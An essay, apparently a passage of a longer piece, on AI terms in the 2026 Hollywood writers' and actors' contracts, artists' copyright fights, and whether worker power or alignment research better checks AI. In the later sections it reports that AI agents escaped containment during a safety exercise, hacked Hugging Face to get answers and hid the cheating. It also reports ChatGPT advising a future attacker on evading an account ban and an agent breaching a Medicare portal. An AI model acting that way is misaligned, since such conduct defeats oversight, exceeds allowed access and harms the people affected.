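Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026. The writers kept everything in Article 72, and their new agreement adds one duty for the studios (WGA, 2026). A company must notify the union if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet to discuss the license if the union asks. The duty applies only if an unaffiliated company is paying for the license to train a commercial system open to the public, so a studio that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to notify the union under this clause.

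Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios also refused to promise writers any of the money. The meeting can cover "remuneration, if any," which is a weak result on the issue Lopez described as the hardest.

The WGA had other priorities, including its health fund, which was in trouble partly because a shrinking industry had left fewer writers in work. The WGA (2026) projected at least $321 million in extra contributions over the new contract. In exchange, the union accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three (WGA, *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, 2026). The writers' AI terms now run until May 2030, although Lopez had pressed the union to act in 2023 because three more years would be too late.

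The actors got more. Their central concern is the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the new terms alongside the old ones.

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as a scanned replica |
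| Altering a performance without new consent | Allowed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but "scripted" means a script the actor had by the time of the scene |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the producer didn't make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | Consent, at least the day rate, and payments for reuse where a live actor would get them |
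| Wholly synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also requires "significant additional value" |

Several of these changes fix problems in the 2023 contract. Producers had learned to build replicas from existing footage, so a rule written with scanning in mind needed updating. The old wording on alterations might have let a producer rely on a script the actor had never seen. These fixes suggest that the clauses needed revising within three years, and the next chance to revise them comes after four years.

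The new contract also stops producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without that rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, and SAG-AFTRA would lose the leverage it used to win the other clauses.

The test for synthetic performers will probably cause the most argument. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but doesn't copy any identifiable one. Producers must show that it adds more than a digital replica could. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* calls the standard very subjective, and an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts as value to the film. SAG-AFTRA can seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned, so studios have some reason to be careful.

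The actors got the same limited notice about training as the writers. SAG-AFTRA did better in advertising, where its *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* (2025) announced its first restrictions on using performers' work to train generative AI. Members ratified the film and television contract with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily (2026).

The 2023 terms have lasted, and studios didn't bargain away any of the writers' protections. It is harder to tell how faithfully studios follow the terms. In WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page last updated in November, the union asks members to report AI they encounter on the job. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, which Article 72 doesn't cover, because a transcript amounts to free written work.

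### Artists without a union contract

Most illustrators and novelists have no contract like this. They usually object first that AI companies copied their work for training without asking, paying or crediting them. Lopez makes the same case for screenwriters, and in his later essay *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here* he calls data a form of labor.

Consent and pay wouldn't protect anyone's job. Even if every illustrator whose work was used for training had agreed and been paid, they could still lose commissions to the finished system. Credit is even harder to provide, because a system learns from a vast number of pictures and usually can't identify which of them shaped a given image.

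Molly Crabapple, who sat on Merchant's gadget tribunal, objected to the use of AI as well as its training. In a May 2023 open letter written with the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting, she asked publishers and newsrooms not to run AI-generated illustrations. Asking buyers to refuse AI images regardless of how the AI was trained is closer to Luddism than a copyright claim is, although publishers risk only embarrassment if they ignore the letter.

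Marx has defended artists who use copyright, which at least carries penalties for infringement. In June 2024 he wrote in Disconnect about a campaign to keep AI training on copyrighted work legal. The campaign was run by Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Activists who had fought the film and music industries in the 2000s now sided with the lobbyists. Marx blamed their "libertarian politics" for leading them to defend some of the most exploitative companies in the world.

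That charge doesn't fit their best argument, which Molly White quotes on her website and Marx would mostly agree with. They argue that requiring a license for training won't stop employers from using AI to push down wages, and that the companies suing over training have long exploited creative workers themselves. Telling artists to rely on copyright treats them as small businesses negotiating with large ones. Artists would do better to demand labor rights, as the WGA did.

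The 2026 contracts support this argument. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so if courts made AI companies buy licenses, the money would go to the studios, which have just refused to guarantee writers a share. The argument is weaker for a freelance illustrator who owns her pictures. She has no employer to strike against, and American antitrust law makes it risky for freelancers to set rates together, so copyright may be her only leverage.

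Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that expensive licenses favor the largest AI companies, because smaller rivals can't afford them. She cites Ross, a legal research startup that closed after Thomson Reuters sued it. This is a real drawback of licensing, though artists might answer that startups aren't entitled to free materials.

American courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work requires permission. In June 2025 two federal judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta against groups of book authors, but Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the judges' reasoning differed sharply. The judge in the Anthropic case found the training lawful but not the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over that library. The judge in the Meta case thought that training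 without permission would often be illegal, but ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case badly. Thomson Reuters won against Ross, whose AI wasn't generative, and an appeals court was still considering that case in 2026. The New York Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI also continues, and the Hollywood unions filed a brief supporting the newspaper in October.

### The 1948 precedent

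Marx doesn't think unions can do all of this alone. He ends his May 2023 article by saying that halting the studios' gains "may require more than that," and recalls the last time the studios had so much power. Before 1948, the major studios owned cinemas and made independent cinemas take their bad films along with the good. The Justice Department won an antitrust case against them, and the resulting Paramount decrees forced them to sell their cinemas and restricted the deals they could make with other cinemas.

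The example supports him only in part. By his own account, studios worked around the decrees, first with blockbusters starting in the 1970s and later with streaming, and the government repealed them in 2020. The decrees also governed dealings between companies. Breaking up today's conglomerates would give writers more potential employers, which should help their pay, but each employer could still replace writers with AI.

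It wouldn't pay anybody for training data either. The WGA has endorsed bills in Congress and California that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. An illustrator could then find out whether developers had used her pictures, but whether she could charge for that use would still depend on the courts or another law.

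## Worker power and alignment research as checks on AI

Union contracts and copyright suits limit what companies may do with AI. Alignment research is technical work meant to make the AI systems themselves pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Many alignment researchers worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They expect that risk to come mainly from superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

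Marx thinks this worry is a fantasy. He doesn't appear to have said outright that worker power, rather than alignment research, is the key check on AI, though his view comes close to implying it.

### What Marx has said

In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, a Disconnect essay dated September 25, 2026, Marx ridiculed the idea that AI could break free within ten years and decide to kill humanity. He thinks the story suits technology executives because it makes their products look more capable than they are, and that it also draws regulators away from "the tangible harms of their products."

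Marx's main example of such a harm is the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the future attacker's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios, but its leadership decided not to tell the authorities. Marx, citing Mother Jones, writes that the attacker opened a second account, got advice from ChatGPT on avoiding another ban, and used it over eight months to plan the attack.

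On October 15, Marx told Democracy Now! that fear of AI wiping out humanity was "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and "a very effective way to distract from the real harms." Truthout carried the interview as *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026). The original, Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), advertises his critique of Senator Bernie Sanders's AI bill. That bill is presumably Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, since Marx supports the senator's other AI bill, a national moratorium on new data centers.

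Marx called that moratorium "essential" in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, published in The Nation in July 2026. He attributes the push for it to public opposition, citing polls in which more than 70 percent of Americans oppose data centers near their communities. Some states and cities had stopped construction before Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill in March. For AI products, he wants "policy that follows the evidence, not the hype," and he praises Ocasio-Cortez for listening to experts and to victims of deepfakes.

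The July essay fits poorly with a reading of Marx as putting workers first. Sanders wants to protect workers from displacement and put a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies. Marx objects that these proposals assume an economic revolution that isn't happening. The essay never mentions unions. Marx called for a union revival in April, but as a remedy for how employers use AI at work, not as a check on AI in general.

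Merchant comes closer, though he wasn't comparing worker power with alignment research either. He told Bateman that the outcome depends on "the level of democracy that the worker has over the technology." His best precedent is the car industry of 60 or 70 years ago, when assembly lines automated much of the work but workers still got good pensions and could afford houses.

### A reconstruction of the argument

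Marx's statements on superintelligence and his April essay on work fit together into an argument, although he hasn't set it out in this form:

1. The serious harms from AI are happening now.
2. They come from what the owners of AI choose to do with it.
3. Talk of superintelligence diverts attention from these harms and flatters the companies.
4. So the remedy is power over the owners, and alignment research is at best a side issue.

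Marx says the first and third of these almost word for word. The second is close to the view he takes from David Noble, that people with capital steer technology to suit themselves. The conclusion is a reconstruction, especially the part about alignment research.

Tumbler Ridge makes it hard to deny that AI is doing serious harm now. But present harms don't rule out later ones, and some, though nowhere near extinction, look like early versions of what alignment researchers fear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide the cheating.

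Marx replies that the technology can't do what people fear. He borrows the author Ted Chiang's phrase "autocomplete on steroids" and says a chatbot just looks for the parts of its dataset that best match a query. That is incorrect, because language models generate text from numerical weights set during training and don't look anything up unless someone connects them to a search tool. Even a correct account of how they work wouldn't rule out what people fear, because a program can break into a server without understanding or sentience.

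The same incident is a problem for the claim about owners' choices, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Marx's podcast offers a partial answer. The notes for Tech Won’t Save Us' *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI* (2026), a November episode with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, attribute problems of this kind to "poor systems management." Companies do decide how much access to give an agent and when to release it, but to decide well they need to know how the agent will behave and how to restrain it. Finding that out is much of what alignment researchers do. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's leadership chose not to tell the authorities, but ChatGPT also violated a limit that OpenAI had set when it gave advice on getting around a ban.

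Other critics share Marx's suspicion of doom talk. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it also obscures military AI. But warnings of doom can suit AI companies and still be true, and Marx offers little evidence that they have diverted attention from existing harms. British Columbia sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge days before his September essay, at the height of the coverage he complains about. Sanders, his example of a politician misled by the companies, co-wrote the moratorium that Marx supports.

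Flattery also has limits as an explanation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill that would forbid anyone to develop AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Vague talk about powerful AI may help a company raise money, but this bill would stop the company from building that AI. Marx's suspicion is more convincing when applied to rules that the companies propose themselves, which, according to the podcast notes, get in the way of real solutions.

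Suppose all three premises are true. Power over the owners could make them slow down, pay compensation or withdraw a product, but it wouldn't give them the knowledge to build a reliable agent. That power also doesn't have to belong to workers. Marx looks to regulators and local opposition as well as unions.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a warehouse operator tells an AI system to raise each packer's output from 200 parcels an hour to 240. The system does this by cutting pauses and warning anyone who falls behind, and more packers get hurt. The system is aligned with the operator because it pursued his goal and stayed within his limits. Making it more obedient would only make things worse for the packers.

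This is Marx's best case, and it resembles real ones. In an extract from Lovely's book, published in Jacobin, workers accuse Amazon of using algorithmic management to monitor and stifle their organizing. Seema Patel, who teaches law at Stanford, says AI lets employers discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in a way no group of human managers could.

An alignment researcher might answer that AI should serve everyone it affects, not only its operator. But somebody still has to decide how many injuries an extra 40 parcels an hour is worth. A union contract that caps the rate at 200 is one way to decide, and it gives packers a say. It also gives the union a reason to care about alignment, because the cap won't protect packers much if the software exceeds it and hides it.

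In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

A labor contract wouldn't have helped, since the Australians whose data the portal handles don't work for OpenAI. A union at OpenAI could at most have protected an employee who warned Australia sooner. A law with a reporting deadline and heavy fines would do more, and Marx would presumably support one. His podcast's explanation, poor systems management, fits the case reasonably well. But a fine only gives a company a reason to prevent the next breach, and the company would still need engineers who know how. By Marx's standard of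 following the evidence, the breach is a reason to take loss of control seriously, at least on this small scale.

A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers are out. If a strike would cost a company $10 million a week but AI can do 80 percent of the work, the loss falls to about $2 million a week, and the company can hold out five times as long for the same total cost. In the Jacobin extract, Lovely notes that automation gave employers a way to replace strikers as early as the nineteenth century.

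Worker power is therefore a strong check only if AI can't do most of the strikers' jobs. Marx believes it can't, and payroll records so far show no widespread job losses. Unions can also prepare, as SAG-AFTRA did by limiting the use of digital replicas during strikes. But they have to win such clauses while they still have leverage, and the clauses don't bind employers who never signed them.

Votes don't lose their power in the same way, so Marx has good reason to care about public opposition to data centers. But votes don't guarantee success. The Luddites had plenty of local support, but they couldn't vote out a Parliament that sent troops against them.

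Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable AI will become. Marx expects it to stay weak, in which case unions keep their leverage and extinction is not a serious worry. His position is consistent, but it depends heavily on that one forecast, because more capable AI would make alignment more important and strikes less effective.

### Three attempts to combine the concerns

Garrison Lovely thinks socialists have their own reasons to take existential risk seriously. His earlier Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), opens with Google cofounder Larry Page, who has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist." It also quotes the AI pioneer Richard Sutton saying that "we should not resist succession." Lovely describes some of the richest men in the world as gambling with everyone else's lives, a familiar complaint on the left.

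In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary of the piece, Lovely starts from economics much like Marx's. An AI that could do any job would be capitalists' ideal worker because it would need no wages and never join a union, so companies have a strong incentive to build it. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, which people who say "just unplug it" overlook. It could threaten humanity without being conscious or malicious. Lovely borrows Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill.

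Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The survey is evidence of what researchers believed, but it doesn't measure the risk. His economic argument shows that companies would run the risk if it exists, not that it does. But it undercuts Marx's habit of treating extinction as the industry's own story, because in Lovely's account the profit motive creates the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders now argues similarly, saying in a statement from his office that companies are losing control of their technology and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" shouldn't decide humanity's future.

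In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) want labor movements to win a ban on dangerous AI research. They start from an argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that safety work can backfire, because preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would lead the public to demand a ban. Cappelen and his coauthors suggest letting accidents happen and making political use of them. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss an accident as a fixable glitch, and that the most dangerous systems might give no warning. They think unemployment would be more effective than accidents at building public support for a ban.

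Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if AI displaced many people quickly and in many countries, those people would see themselves as victims of the same shock. Unions could organize them, ally them with threatened small businesses, and press governments for an international ban on the most advanced AI research. The ban would protect jobs and, as a side effect, humanity. Slow displacement wouldn't have this effect, because new jobs would appear, governments would quiet protest with small concessions, and workers would blame themselves for not retraining.

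Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that safety advocates might have to support faster automation for now and oppose labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because such measures would reduce the anger. Marx and Merchant want almost the opposite. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could feed authoritarian politics or terrorism. They answer that society already lets firms replace workers with machines after due notice, and that slowing deployment alone would not stop the dangerous research. They also admit that one group of advocates would have to speed up automation while another rallied the people it harmed, and that the plan might fail if people found out about it.

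The evidence weakens their case. They cite the Stanford payroll study as a sign that widespread automation is arguably under way, but weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs is closer to the slow displacement that they say prevents a movement. Their plan could also fail if dangerous systems arrive before mass unemployment does. They reply that investors need profitable products first, so automation should come early, but the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach came without any mass displacement. Workers may not need mass unemployment to organize either. Hollywood's writers and actors organized against AI in 2023, before it had taken many of their jobs, and a union could back limits on dangerous research without anyone first making its members poorer.

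AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect society, tries to consider long-term risk without prioritizing it. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take risks at every time scale seriously. But they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. They argue that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present concern, including human rights. They add that the percentages are personal judgments, unsupported by past cases.

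They are right that this kind of calculation can outweigh every other concern, but the case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive today means about 80 million expected deaths. The real chance may be far lower, and nobody can calculate it reliably, but that uncertainty is no reason to treat it as zero.

Müller and Spielkamp's better point is that violations of rights can erode democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to coordinate against any catastrophe. On this view, assessing how AI affects people's rights and giving workplaces and communities more power over AI would also prepare society for larger dangers. Marx could probably accept this more easily than the other two positions, since he would only have to leave the long-term question open. But it offers no technical way to deal with an agent that escapes its controls.

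### Should safety advocates ally with Luddites?

Some people concerned about AI safety don't want help from neo-Luddites. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* was posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2022, during artists' protests against AI images. The artists wanted to restrict data, but the post argues that AI progress also depends on computing power and better algorithms, which would continue to advance. It suggests that if copyright law limited training to works in the public domain, AI might resemble a person from 95 years ago, and researchers could lose material they need for alignment. A bad law might also be hard to replace with a better one.

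Commenters replied that artists were mostly asking for consent or payment, not a ban on training. They also pointed out that the post hadn't shown that a restriction would slow alignment research more than risky development, which is what matters. Both replies are fair. The post, now four years old, also makes a large concession: backing imperfect rules from friendly groups would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI were less than five years away.

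The post's objection to data limits also barely applies to the data center moratorium, which restricts computing power. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presented that bill as a way to keep humanity safe, while Marx supports it mainly because of data centers' effects on power bills, water and neighborhoods. They can support the same bill without agreeing about superintelligence. The alliance might not last, though, because Marx could be satisfied with strict rules on energy and water that let construction resume, whereas someone worried about extinction would want construction to stay paused. The post also warns of an "overhang," in which progress jumps when a restriction suddenly ends.

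### The OpenAI dismissals

The two concerns may overlap most inside the AI companies. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

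The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

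The public accounts don't settle who is right. A union contract could have helped, because such contracts commonly require an employer to show just cause for a dismissal and let a neutral arbitrator decide. OpenAI could still have fired the researchers if they did mishandle secrets, but if it really fired them for being candid with an evaluator, they might have got their jobs back, and colleagues would have less reason to keep quiet. Stronger protection might also have mattered before the Tumbler Ridge attack, when people inside OpenAI were concerned about the future attacker and its leaders decided not to alert the authorities.

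Protecting employees doesn't guarantee caution, however, because workers with real power over an AI company's owners can use it to keep the company growing. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired as chief executive, and he was back within days. Many of the staff held shares in the company's future profits.
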